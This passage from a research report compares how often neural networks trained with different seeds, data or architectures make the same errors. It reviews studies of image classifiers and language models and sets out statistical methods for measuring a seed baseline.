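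If a set of seeds is strictly calibrated, an answer that no seed chooses is never correct, so there should be almost no items that every seed misses. With 100 calibrated runs and three options, chance could make all the runs miss at most about 0.7% of the items, but the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues all missed the same 5.4% of MNLI. At least some of those shared errors must come from something that pushes all the runs the same way.

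### When every seed is confidently wrong

On unfamiliar data, networks that differ only in seed can agree often and still be wrong most of the time. Jiang and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on photographs in seven categories, and tested them on cartoons from the same categories. The average error rate was 67.2%, but two networks with different seeds disagreed on only 21.0% of the cartoons. If the networks had been calibrated, their error rate would have been about the same as their disagreement rate.

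The seeds agreed on 79.0% of the cartoons, and both can have been right on at most 32.8%, so they gave the *same wrong answer* on at least 46%. They shared at least 84% of their errors, counting every cartoon that both got wrong. These figures alone place phi between 0.52 and 1.

This is overconfidence shared across seeds, and it resembles the structural failures that D'Amour and colleagues describe. Part of the cause may be that every network in this comparison began with the same pretrained weights, apart from a new final layer.

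Unfamiliar data doesn't always have this effect. Networks trained on cartoons and tested on sketches had an error rate of 26.7% and a disagreement rate of 24.0%, close to what the rule predicts. The effect can also occur when the training and test images come from the same source. In their 2023 paper, Jiang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how blue they were and split them into five equal groups. In the middle group, networks were right on 59% of the images but agreed on 69%.

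Shared overconfidence is the worst case for someone who uses a second seed to check the first, because the two models agree most of the time and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Common and rare features

Calibration describes how errors relate across seeds, but not what the networks have learned. In a 2023 paper, Jiang and colleagues tried to describe what they learn, using the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier. They defined a feature as one of the main directions in which the activity of a network's last hidden layer varies, and they counted features from two networks as the same if those features responded similarly to the test images. This gave 680 distinct features.

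A few features appeared in a large proportion of the images, while most were rare. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Images that the networks classified with high confidence tended to contain few features, mostly common ones. The more features two networks shared, the higher the minimum proportion of mistakes they made together, although this proportion varied widely among pairs that shared few features.

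The researchers built a simplified two-class model on these observations. In this model, some images contain a few common features and the others contain many rare ones. Each network can learn only a limited number of features, and it is more likely to learn common ones. A network classifies an image correctly if it has learned any of the image's features, and guesses otherwise. When two networks both guess, they are more likely to make the same guess if they have learned some of the same features.

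The following example uses the paper's default settings, but the results are this report's arithmetic. Common-feature images make up 70% of the total. For each class, a network learns 7 of the 20 common features and 3 of the 180 rare ones. About 8% of the common-feature images and 84% of the rare-feature images contain none of the features it learned. The network guesses on these images and is wrong half the time, so its error rates are 4% and 42% respectively, or 15.5% overall. Four-fifths of its errors are on rare-feature images.

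If networks guess independently, two of them still share 35% of their errors, more than twice the 15.5% expected by chance, because both do poorly on the rare-feature images. Phi is 0.23 in this case. Under the default setting, two networks with a common feature have a 90% chance of making the same guess. This raises the proportion of shared errors to 62% and phi to 0.55, which is close to the value for BERT.

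Uneven coverage in the training data therefore accounts for less than half of the correlation in this example. The rest comes from the matching guesses, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the networks' similar built-in preferences. But they chose the 90% figure by intuition, and nobody has measured it. With these settings, disagreement would equal error only if the figure were about 72%, so the model can produce either the rule or an excess of shared errors like BERT's, depending on the figure chosen. Experiments on merged categories and blue images did agree with two of the model's predictions, that merging categories would leave the gap between agreement and accuracy about the same and that regrouping the images could change it.

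### Shared errors that come from the test

A wrong answer key can cause two models to be marked wrong on the same items even if their training has nothing in common. In the invented test described earlier, 4.4% of the items have the wrong key. If two developers' models answer those items correctly and independently miss about 10% of the others, each is marked wrong on 14% of the test. Both are marked wrong on 5.4% of the items, compared with 2.0% if their measured errors were independent, and their error correlation is 0.28.

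Dividing by the seed baseline doesn't remove this effect. If each recipe has a baseline of 0.60, as BERT does on MRPC, the ceiling is also 0.60 and the corrected correlation is 0.47. The wrong labels produce all of that correlation, even though it looks like a substantial similarity between the recipes. Images with several objects but only one accepted label can have the same effect on otherwise good models, as can any item too hard for every current method. An error correlation between two developers' models is evidence of shared training data only to the extent that it exceeds the correlation the test would produce without shared data.

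## How much further do errors diverge when the data or architecture also changes?

For image classifiers, changing the architecture adds less disagreement than a new seed produces on its own. A new dataset can add more, at least when the training objective changes with it. This evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves or knew how others had trained. Similar experiments exist for language models, but nobody seems to have published error correlations from them that separate the effect of the data from that of the seed.

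### Fifty image classifiers of similar accuracy

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, suspected that earlier studies had compared only similar training methods when they found that accurate image classifiers make similar predictions however they are trained. They collected 82 models, including some that used contrastive learning, where a network learns to match related inputs, such as a picture and its caption, instead of predicting a label. They compared each model with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and grouped the models by whether they differed from it only in seed, or in hyperparameters, architecture, training objective or training dataset.

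The categories are cumulative because a new architecture usually needs its own hyperparameters, and the models trained on a new dataset often also have a new objective and architecture.

A more accurate model differs from the base model simply by making fewer errors, so the main comparison used only models with an accuracy between 74% and 78%. Fifty models fell within this band. For each one, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured the share of images that either it or the base model, but not both, classified correctly. This share depends only on which answers are right, so it converts exactly to phi even though ImageNet has a thousand classes. (The phi values in this section are this report's arithmetic and take 76.2% as the base model's accuracy.)

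| What differs from the base model | Models | Exactly one model right | Phi | Accuracy of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 1 | 8.5% | 0.77 | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.77 | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 0.65–0.67 | 77.9–78.4% |
| Training dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 0.37–0.65 | 79.7–83.4% |

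The seed alone produces much of the divergence in every row. Changing only the seed gives 8.5% divergence, compared with averages of 9.5% for new hyperparameters, 11.7% for a new architecture and 18.4% for a new dataset. If the other models vary as much between seeds as ResNet-50 does, seed noise accounts for about 90%, 72% and 46% of those averages. The mildest hyperparameter changes, such as a little dropout, added no measurable divergence.

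Under the same assumption, the seed baseline of 0.77 is also the ceiling on phi. The architecture pairs average about 88% of that ceiling, so nearly the same images are hard for all these architectures. ALIGN, a contrastive network trained on a large separate collection of images and captions, is the most different model and reaches only 49% of the ceiling.

The baseline comes from a single pair of ResNet-50s, and one count in the paper's appendix conflicts with it. According to the appendix, both models misclassify 7,154 of the 50,000 images, but the figures in the table imply about 9,800. The table is probably right, because the lower count would mean that exactly one of the two models is right on 19% of the images, which seems too high. Two models must give different labels whenever only one of them is right, and the ResNet-50 copies of D'Amour and colleagues gave different labels on only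 about 16% of ImageNet photographs.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also combined each model with the base model, after adjusting both so that their confidence matched their accuracy. Combining two models that differed only in random seed raised accuracy by about one point. Combining ResNet-50 with ALIGN raised it by about seven points, although ALIGN is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on its own.

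Part of the reason is that ResNet-50 and ALIGN both miss only 12.7% of the images, while two seeds of ResNet-50 both miss 19.6%. The combined answer is also correct more often when exactly one model is right, about 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and ALIGN compared with about 63% for the two seeds (again this report's arithmetic). When two models are trained very differently, each tends to be more confident than the other on the images that only it gets right. Two seeds show no such difference in confidence, so averaging their predictions does little to favor the correct one.

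Adding much weaker models to a strong one can still improve accuracy if their training is different enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that had 82.9% accuracy and reached 86.7% by adding only models with accuracy below 77.5%.

### How much of the dataset effect comes from the data?

ALIGN and ResNet-50 differ in more than their training images. ALIGN learned from captions and classified the ImageNet photographs without any training on ImageNet's labels. The paper's appendix seems to include four networks both with and without such training, so comparing the two versions gives a rough check on how much that training matters.

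| Network | Phi with ResNet-50, no training on ImageNet labels | Phi with ResNet-50, after training on them |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 0.40 (63.3% accurate) | 0.54 (75.7%) |
| CLIP, large | 0.41 (76.6%) | 0.50 (85.0%) |
| ALIGN | 0.37 (75.5%) | 0.49 (84.7%) |
| BiT | 0.36 (65.6%) | 0.53 (82.9%) |

For the first three networks, the extra training only fitted a simple classifier on top of the finished network, yet it made their errors noticeably more like ResNet-50's. Greater accuracy can't explain this for ALIGN and the large CLIP, because the gain moved them further from ResNet-50's accuracy, which lowers the highest phi they could reach. Perhaps a classifier can learn some of ImageNet's labelling conventions only from its labels, such as which of several objects in a picture counts as the answer. If so, part of the apparent dataset effect comes from learning those conventions.

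The rest is probably a real effect of the data, the objective or both. After training on ImageNet labels, all four networks still correlate less with ResNet-50 than any of the 17 architectures does.

Two models trained with ordinary labels help separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, but their results differ. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, has a phi of 0.65 with ResNet-50, well within the range for architecture alone. BiT, which was trained on the separate JFT dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, has a phi of 0.53, compared with 0.67 for EfficientNet-B3, a model of similar accuracy trained only on ImageNet. A new dataset may therefore reduce error correlation only if it differs enough from the original.

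The kinds of images each model classifies better also suggest that the training data has an effect. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that the small CLIP model was better on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 on animals and other natural subjects. They found a similar split between CLIP and SimCLR, another contrastive model, which was trained on ImageNet. They suspect that CLIP's training data is the cause, though the architectures of CLIP and SimCLR also differ.

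ResNet-50 and ALIGN have different training datasets, architectures and objectives, and ALIGN was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Their errors still correlate at 0.37, about half the seed baseline. The two training sets may share some images, but wrong labels and ambiguous photographs could produce much of this correlation without any shared data.

### Architectures that are further apart

The image results agree with earlier evidence that changing the architecture makes errors diverge only slightly more than changing the seed does. Meding and colleagues found an error consistency of about 0.7 whether they changed the seed or the architecture, and Zhong and colleagues' larger BERT differed from a smaller one by only about a point more than seed noise would produce. But most of these networks resemble each other. In the 2021 comparison, the architecture least like ResNet-50 was a vision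 transformer, and it had the lowest phi of that group, 0.60.

Less similar methods can make quite different errors, even with the same training data. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on 500. Two methods based on decision trees made highly correlated errors, and so did two convolutional networks (the usual design for images). But the convolutional networks' errors correlated only weakly with those of the other methods. The training sets were small and the researchers did not try to make the models accurate, so good classifiers may show different levels of correlation. They also didn't retrain any model with a second seed, so it isn't clear how close the similar pairs came to the correlation between models that differ only in seed.

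The same paper reports more widespread correlations among language models from several developers after fine-tuning on financial news. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared transformer architecture. The models' pretraining text probably overlaps as well, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Experiments that hold the training text constant find little difference between language-model architectures. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained small transformers, state-space models (Mamba) and recurrent networks (RWKV), using six seeds for each architecture. They gave matching runs the same text at the same steps, and compared the log-probabilities that the models assigned to words in new sentences. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the correlation was at least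 0.93, both between seeds and between architectures.

This correlation is weaker evidence about errors than it looks. It was already that high after 80 training steps, when a language model has learned little beyond how common each word is. Michaelov and colleagues found that, after the earliest steps, word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the surrounding words explained at least half the variation in the models' predictions. The predictions of any two language models that have learned these patterns will correlate strongly over ordinary text, even if the models fail on different test questions.

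### A design that separates seed from data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, has the best design for separating the effects of seed and data in language models. It covers 1,050 models, pretrained on 25 datasets at 14 sizes with three seeds each. At the largest size, 1 billion parameters, all three seeds ran to completion on up to 100 billion tokens, but at smaller sizes the second and third seeds stopped early. Models of the same size share an architecture and training method, so any two differ either in the seed alone or in both the seed and the data.

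Any two datasets A and B give three pairs of models that share dataset A, three that share B, and nine that combine a model from each. The floor on disagreement requires all three kinds of comparison. If disagreement is the share of questions on which exactly one model of a pair is right, the effect of the data is the average disagreement of the mixed pairs minus the average of the two seed baselines. Both baselines can be measured, so this calculation doesn't need the assumption, required for the image classifiers, that one recipe is as repeatable as the other. Across all 25 datasets, the 1-billion-parameter models supply 75 pairs that differ only in seed and 2,700 that differ in data. If the same seed number gives the same initial weights on every dataset, the 900 of those 2,700 pairs that share a seed number should be left out.

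Magnusson and colleagues compared average scores on ten multiple-choice tests to find out whether experiments with small models can show which dataset will produce the best large model. For some datasets, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across seeds on most tests. Even so, ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models picked the better of two about 80% of the time. The data therefore has a consistent effect on *how many* questions a model gets right. But a better dataset might make every question slightly easier or fix one group of errors, and average scores can't distinguish these cases.

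Nobody seems to have published an error correlation for these models, but Magnusson and colleagues released the models and their evaluations, which could be used to calculate one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DataDecide* page also has right-or-wrong records for 37,553 test items, but it lists only one "subject", so it may not have a separate record for every model.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports an item-level correlation in refusals, rather than factual errors, of 0.81 between runs on the same data and 0.78 between runs on different data.

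### Cognitive biases and the pretrained model

Most developers also train their models further on instructions and example answers, which could also make the models more or less alike. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which training stage gives language models their cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". For each of 32 biases, they compared a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers to versions designed to trigger the bias.

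In one study, researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave twelve models. If biases come from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases. If biases come from pretraining, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model should be more alike.

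The pretrained network affected the models' biases more than the instruction data did. The average distance between two models' sets of bias scores was 1.18 when they shared a pretrained network and 1.33 when they did not. It was 1.24 when they shared instruction data and 1.28 when they did not. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. But both effects were fairly small, and even models with the same pretrained network were nearly as far apart as models with different ones.

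Itzhak and colleagues used the three seeds to measure how much the bias scores vary by chance, and found slightly more variation than in MMLU scores. The seeds also kept the comparison of pretraining and instruction data from depending on single runs. When the researchers averaged the bias scores over the three seeds, the correlation with the original developers' fine-tuned model was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These values are modest partly because of chance and partly because the researchers used a fine-tuning method that takes less compute and a much smaller sample of Flan.

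These are all fine-tuning seeds. The experiment uses only one pretraining run each of OLMo and T5, which differ in architecture, size, data and pretraining seed. It can therefore show that biases follow a particular pretrained network, but not that they follow its training data. A second OLMo, pretrained on the same text with a new seed, might have different biases.

Measurements of attention also suggest that later training changes a model less than repeating its pretraining with a different seed does. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version agreed at 0.97. Pairs of models pretrained with different seeds agreed at 0.82, though they were scored on longer documents.

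### Were the datasets different enough?

Changing the dataset had a large effect in some of the image experiments, but the refusal result suggests a small effect for language models. These results may be compatible, because the datasets in *DataDecide* are much more alike than ImageNet and the captioned images behind ALIGN. At least 16 of the 25 are filtered, trimmed or blended versions of another. Several leave out a single component of a collection called Dolma, such as its code or its Reddit posts, and three mix Dolma with another dataset in different proportions. Many of the others come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two *DataDecide* models with different training datasets may therefore still have trained on many of the same pages.

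A small average effect across such datasets is weak evidence about datasets with no text in common. It could also hide large differences between a few pairs. The 300 pairs of datasets range from near-duplicates to largely separate selections of text, so plotting error correlation against overlap would be more informative than reporting one average. If shared text causes shared errors, the correlation should fall as the overlap shrinks.

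Most companies don't publish their datasets, so it is hard to know whether commercial datasets differ more than these. The companies probably all use large parts of the public web, as *DataDecide* does. But they also add licensed, purchased or machine-written text, use different mixes of languages, and put their models through much more training after pretraining. Regressions on public leaderboards can't isolate the effect of the data either, because the models there differ in all these respects at once.

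The balance between seed and data effects at 1 billion parameters may also be a poor guide to the balance in much larger models. If the trend that Fehlauer and colleagues found in the Pythia models continues, seed noise will be smaller in commercial models, and the same difference in data will account for a larger share of the disagreement. The fine-tuned BERT models showed the opposite trend.

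## How should a seed baseline be measured, and what can distort it?

To measure a seed baseline, a researcher needs several complete training runs of each recipe, all scored on the same items. The uncertainty estimate must account for the choice of both runs and items. Fine-tuning every run from one shared checkpoint (a saved state of a model) makes the baseline too high, while guessing and randomly sampled answers usually make it too low.

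### From training runs to pairs

Suppose a researcher trains five runs each of recipes A and B and gives them all the same questions in the same prompt format. The results form a grid with a row for each question, a column for each run, and a 1 wherever a run got a question wrong. There are 10 pairs of A runs, 10 pairs of B runs and 25 mixed pairs. Averaging phi within each group gives the two baselines and the cross-recipe correlation, which are all the inputs to the corrected ratio. The researcher should also keep each run's answers, because CAPA and the rate at which two runs agree when both are wrong depend on them. The researcher should set any rule for discarding failed runs before anyone looks at the correlations.

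Joint failures are easy to count without going through the pairs. If $k$ of $n$ runs miss a question, the share of pairs in which both runs miss it is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If 3 of 5 runs miss a question, the chance that two different runs picked at random both miss it is 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.30. Squaring 3/5 would give 0.36, which is too high because it also pairs each run with itself.

The seed must not control which examples go into the training and test sets. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained small neural networks on California house prices with 50 model seeds, and then with 50 random splits of the data. The gap between the best and worst test error was 8% of the median error across model seeds and 25% across splits. The 25% gap isn't a seed effect, because a new split changes both the training data and the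 test items.

### Resampling seeds and items

Sellam and colleagues published a method for estimating uncertainty, the Multi-Bootstrap, together with their 25 copies of BERT. A bootstrap treats the available data as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new samples from it, with replacement, to find out how much a result could have varied. The Multi-Bootstrap does this for seeds and test items at once:

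1. Record every run's score on every item.
2. Draw as many seeds as there are in the collection, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw a new set of test items in the same way.
4. Average the drawn seeds' scores on the drawn items.
5. Repeat the draws many times (1,000 in their examples). The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the original one.

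If each pretrained copy has several fine-tuning runs, step 4 first averages over those runs, because they are not separate evidence about pretraining.

The same steps can compare two training methods, with each draw using the same items for both. In a *paired* design, both methods start from the same pretrained copies, so each draw also uses the same seeds for both. In an *unpaired* design, the two sets of models share no pretrained copies, so each draw uses separate seeds for each method. A one-sided p-value is the share of draws in which the difference has the wrong sign.

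Sellam and colleagues used both paired and unpaired designs to study gender bias in their pronoun classifiers. They first trained each of the 25 copies a little further on text with randomly swapped pronouns, which reduced the bias correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (paired test, p = 0.001). They also trained 25 new models on such text from the beginning. These averaged 0.19, but the further drop was not statistically significant (unpaired test, p = 0.132). The p-value for that drop fell to 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and kept the 60 occupations fixed, and to 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, so ignoring either source of variation would have made weak evidence look much stronger.

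Often only one training run of the other model in a comparison is available, as with most commercial models. Sellam and colleagues recommend treating such a model as fixed and reporting where it falls in the distribution of the retrained models. This supports a conclusion about the released model, but not about its training recipe.

### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

Ten runs make 45 pairs, and each run is in nine of them, so one odd run affects a fifth of the pairs. The two damaged runs among the ten largest Pythia models would affect 17 of the 45.

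If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of phi for one pair and $\rho$ is the correlation between the phis of two pairs that share a run, the average over all the pairs of $n$ runs has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n(n-1)/2}\,\big[1 + 2(n-2)\rho\big]$$

with the test items held fixed. The correlation $\rho$ can't exceed one half. At that limit, the 45 pairs are worth only five independent ones, which is the number of pairs one can form from ten runs without using any run twice. An ordinary standard error computed from 45 pairs could then be three times too small. The pairs also share the test items, so an unusual set of questions shifts all of them together.

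The Multi-Bootstrap avoids this mistake because it resamples runs rather than pairs, but it was designed for average scores and needs several changes to work for correlations.

Resampling runs with replacement often selects the same run twice, and a run's correlation with itself is 1. With five runs, two draws pick the same run a fifth of the time, so a true baseline of 0.65 would appear as about 0.72. Leaving out every pair made of two copies of one run corrects this. With three seeds per recipe, as in *DataDecide*, one resample in nine would consist of the same run three times, leaving no usable pairs. In that case, a simpler check is to drop each run in turn and measure how much the average changes.

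Averaging the fine-tuning runs of each pretrained copy is right for measuring accuracy but wrong for error correlation, because it removes part of the chance variation that the baseline should include. Zhong and colleagues' BASE models have a phi of 0.65 between single runs with different pretraining seeds. Averaging five fine-tuning runs of each pretrained copy first would raise the correlation to about 0.84. The baseline should instead be the average of the phis computed between single runs from different copies. With 25 copies and five fine-tuning runs of each, 250 of the 7,750 pairs of runs share a copy and should be left out.

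Each draw should use one set of questions to compute both baselines and the cross-recipe correlation. An unusually easy set then affects all three, and the interval for the corrected ratio accounts for this shared effect.

These changes weaken the mathematical guarantee. Sellam and colleagues proved that their method works for scores that are averages over items, given enough seeds and items. They conjectured that it also works for other measures that behave like averages in large samples. Phi for a given pair is probably one of these, but their proof also assumes an average over single seeds, not pairs. One could test the adapted version on simulated runs with a known baseline before relying on it.

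### How many items and how many runs?

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, studied how precisely one can measure the similarity of two given classifiers. Earlier studies had mostly reported error consistency without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues resampled the test items, keeping each item's two right-or-wrong results together, and recalculated kappa each time.

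They also built a simple model for planning experiments. In it, one classifier answers at random with a given accuracy, and the other copies its result with probability $p_{\text{copy}}$ and otherwise answers independently. If both are equally accurate, error consistency equals $p_{\text{copy}}$.

One way to interpret a seed baseline is to suppose that the training recipe determines the result on some items, so that all its runs are right or all are wrong, and that each run errs independently on the rest. If the error rate is the same in both groups, the baseline equals the share of items whose results the recipe determines. A baseline of 0.65 would then mean that the recipe determines 65% of the results, though many other patterns of item failure probabilities would produce the same number.

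With a true error consistency of 0.5 and 400 items, the simulated 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, and it was wider for classifiers that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, so 1,000 items would give an interval about 0.13 wide, and narrowing it to 0.05 would take more than 6,000. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 items and an accuracy near 75%, and advise against going above 90%. Two models that are each 95% accurate on 1,000 questions make only 50 errors each, so a few more or fewer shared errors change the result considerably.

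When accuracy is high, short tests also bias the estimate downwards. A resample may contain none of one model's errors, and kappa is then zero regardless of how the other model performs.

These problems affected published results. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 comparison of 52 image models with human observers. They confirmed that people agree with each other more than the models agree with people, but each model's uncertainty interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely networks resemble the brain, any of the top ten models on this measure could have been the second best.

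Klein and colleagues' intervals treat the two classifiers as fixed. A claim about training recipes also has to account for variation between runs, and adding test items doesn't remove that uncertainty. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated accuracy comparisons in medical imaging, adding a seed variance for each model to the usual sampling variance. When accuracy had a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds, a one-point difference between two models was unreliable however large the test set was.

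Sanchez and colleagues may have counted some of the noise twice. The seed variation they assumed came from studies with test sets of only 16 to 188 cases, where much of the difference between runs may come from the small test set. Jordan proved that the variance in accuracy across runs on a test set is, on average, larger than the variance in the runs' true accuracy. For his fully trained image classifiers, it was about twenty times as large. Sanchez and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller on larger test sets.

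For error correlation, the number of runs needed depends on whether runs differ question by question or in whole groups of questions. Jordan gives an example of runs differing question by question. Of 60,000 runs, 36.2% were right about one image, 60.7% about another, and 21.8% about both, almost exactly the 22.0% expected if the two results were independent. When nearly all items behave like this, every pair of runs has about the same phi on a long test, so a handful of runs is enough. HANS requires more because runs differ there on whole families of sentences.

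The runs also have to be complete. In Jordan's experiments with only 4 passes through the data instead of 64, accuracy varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.56 points, although independent errors would have produced 0.22. Some of these short runs were better overall than others. Cutting training short to run more seeds would therefore give the baseline for a different training recipe.

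### Accuracy, guessing and sampled answers

Unequal accuracy lowers the error consistency that two models can reach. Klein and colleagues extended their copying model to unequal accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$\kappa = p_{\text{copy}}\cdot\frac{1 - a_1^2 - (1-a_1)^2}{1 - a_1a_2 - (1-a_1)(1-a_2)}$$

In the earlier example, one model misses 10 questions and another misses the same 10 and 20 more. Kappa is 0.41 whichever model is the copier. If the weaker model is the copier, it copies 78% of the stronger one's results, and the fraction is 0.53. If the stronger model is the copier, it copies only 33%, and the fraction is 1.24. So when accuracies are unequal, one can't read kappa as a share of copied results without saying which model copies the other.

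The fraction equals 1 when the reference model is right half the time, whatever the other model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend making tests hard enough that the human observers, who serve as their reference, get half the items right. For two developers' models, one could choose harder questions or compare only models of similar accuracy, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did. One should use separate runs to choose the questions, to avoid the selection bias that affected Meding and colleagues' trimmed set of images.

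Guessing hides what the runs have in common. Suppose every run of a recipe knows the answers to the same 20% of a four-option test and guesses independently on the rest. Their phi is only 0.38, even though they have identical knowledge. If they all know the same 80%, phi is 0.71. On a test where they know nothing, as with the Pythia models on the harder benchmarks, phi is zero if they guess at random and 1 if they all choose the third option every time. Neither value depends on which questions are hard for the recipe.

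Sampling a language model's answers also lowers phi between seeds, because it adds randomness to the model's right-or-wrong record. Giving each model the test twice shows by how much. Suppose each model's two records correlate at 0.80, and records from different seeds correlate at 0.60. With enough repeated answers to average out the sampling, the correlation between seeds would be 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

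Taking each model's most probable answer removes sampling noise. A study should use the same method for the baseline and the comparison between developers. If it measures the baseline without sampling but compares developers on sampled answers, the baseline will be too high for that comparison, and the training recipes will look more different than they are.

Starting every run from the same pretrained checkpoint also sets the ceiling too high, because the runs share whatever that one pretraining run happened to learn. Adding more fine-tuning runs from that checkpoint doesn't help. McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuning runs all started from one checkpoint, so they count as a single observation of pretraining.

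### Runs with the same seed still diverge

Training a model twice with the same seed often gives different results, because graphics cards can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured this effect by training 100 small image classifiers for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. All the classifiers were about 90% accurate. The table gives the average disagreement between two of them.

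| What varied | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics card's software | 10.5% |
| All of these | 10.7% |

Variation in rounding alone had almost as much effect as all sources of variation combined. No seed controls it, so a researcher can only switch it off, which made training about 15% slower in the software that Summers and Dinneen tested.

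One experiment changed a single weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else fixed. In one run, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten points after three passes through the data, although both finished at about 90%. Over many such runs, this change caused roughly as much variation as any other source.

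Summers and Dinneen conclude that training is unstable, so any disturbance grows to about the same size. This could also explain why, in Dodge and colleagues' experiments, varying only the initial weights or only the data order produced nearly as much spread in scores as varying both.

The result may not hold for every training procedure, because Jordan reproduced it but found that it depended on the length of training. He also cites studies that disagree about whether initial weights or data order matters more. Training on ordinary processors can avoid nondeterminism altogether. Raste and colleagues repeated a run 50 times on such processors with the seeds fixed and got the same result each time. Jordan also cites Zhuang and colleagues (2022) on tools for making training deterministic.

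The timing of a perturbation also matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this effect fades quickly as training continues. Summers and Dinneen saw a much slower decline. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before letting the runs differ, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. The results may be compatible, since Summers and Dinneen's runs kept receiving different random choices until the end, which could push them apart even when a single small perturbation no longer would.

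"Changing only the seed" therefore usually means training again with everything but chance held fixed. This is still the right comparison for a seed baseline, which doesn't need to separate one source of chance from another. If Summers and Dinneen's result carries over to large language models, the source a study varied also makes little difference. A second run with the *same* seed can serve as a rough substitute for a run with a new one, though in the jailbreak study such repeats were slightly more alike than runs with different seeds.

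Branching several runs from a half-trained model would save much of the cost, but Kwok and colleagues' result suggests that the branches would stay too similar. (They measured distances between weights, the loss on the path between two networks and the similarity of internal activity, so the effect on shared errors is an inference.)

### Should the hyperparameters vary too?

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects to the common practice in language-processing research of training two architectures with several seeds each and concluding from the scores that one is better. Varying only the seed leaves the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed, so it produces "a small biased slice of the family" of models an architecture could yield. He recommends varying all the hyperparameters. Of 85 papers he reviewed, 24 compared performance by varying only seeds, and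 another 24 relied on a single fixed seed, which he also considers risky.

The objection would apply to a seed baseline used to describe everything a developer might have built. But one needs only the chance variation within a fixed recipe to tell whether two released models differ more than two runs of the same training would. Hyperparameters have to stay fixed to measure this, because changing them would add the variation between recipes. Bethard himself counts measuring a model's sensitivity to the seed as a safe use of random seeds.

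The second question comes up when someone wants to know whether two companies' models differ more than two models that *one* company could reasonably have made from the same data. For two-option questions, the two quantities are related by

$$d_{\text{family}} = d_{\text{seed}} + 2\,E\big[\operatorname{Var}_h(\theta_h)\big]$$

where $d_{\text{family}}$ is the expected disagreement between two models with independently chosen hyperparameters, $d_{\text{seed}}$ is the average seed disagreement within a recipe, and the last term is the variance of an item's failure probability across settings $h$, averaged over the test. A family can't disagree less than its recipes do on average. In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' image experiments, varying the hyperparameters added only about one percentage point on average.

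Bethard also treats the seed as a hyperparameter, and advises researchers to try several and keep the best. For fully trained image classifiers, such selection would hardly affect a seed baseline, because Jordan's best run on one half of the test images was no better than average on the other half. He found the same for fine-tuning the smaller version of BERT, but the larger version's runs differed in real quality. A baseline for models like the larger BERT should use the best run from each of several groups of seeds, so each run in the baseline requires several training runs.

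A family baseline also depends on which settings the researcher varies and how far. A wide range of learning rates will produce some poor models, and the models will disagree more as the range widens. Companies rarely publish the settings they tried and rejected, so an outsider would have to guess the range.

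## How do published cross-developer correlations look beside the seed baseline?

Language models from different developers share errors far more often than they would by guessing at random. But no cross-developer study seems to have measured a seed baseline for most of the models it compares, so we can't tell from the published figures how close the models' error correlations come to that baseline. Two rough substitutes for the baseline suggest that some pairs reach about two-thirds of it, perhaps more.

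### Agreement on two leaderboards

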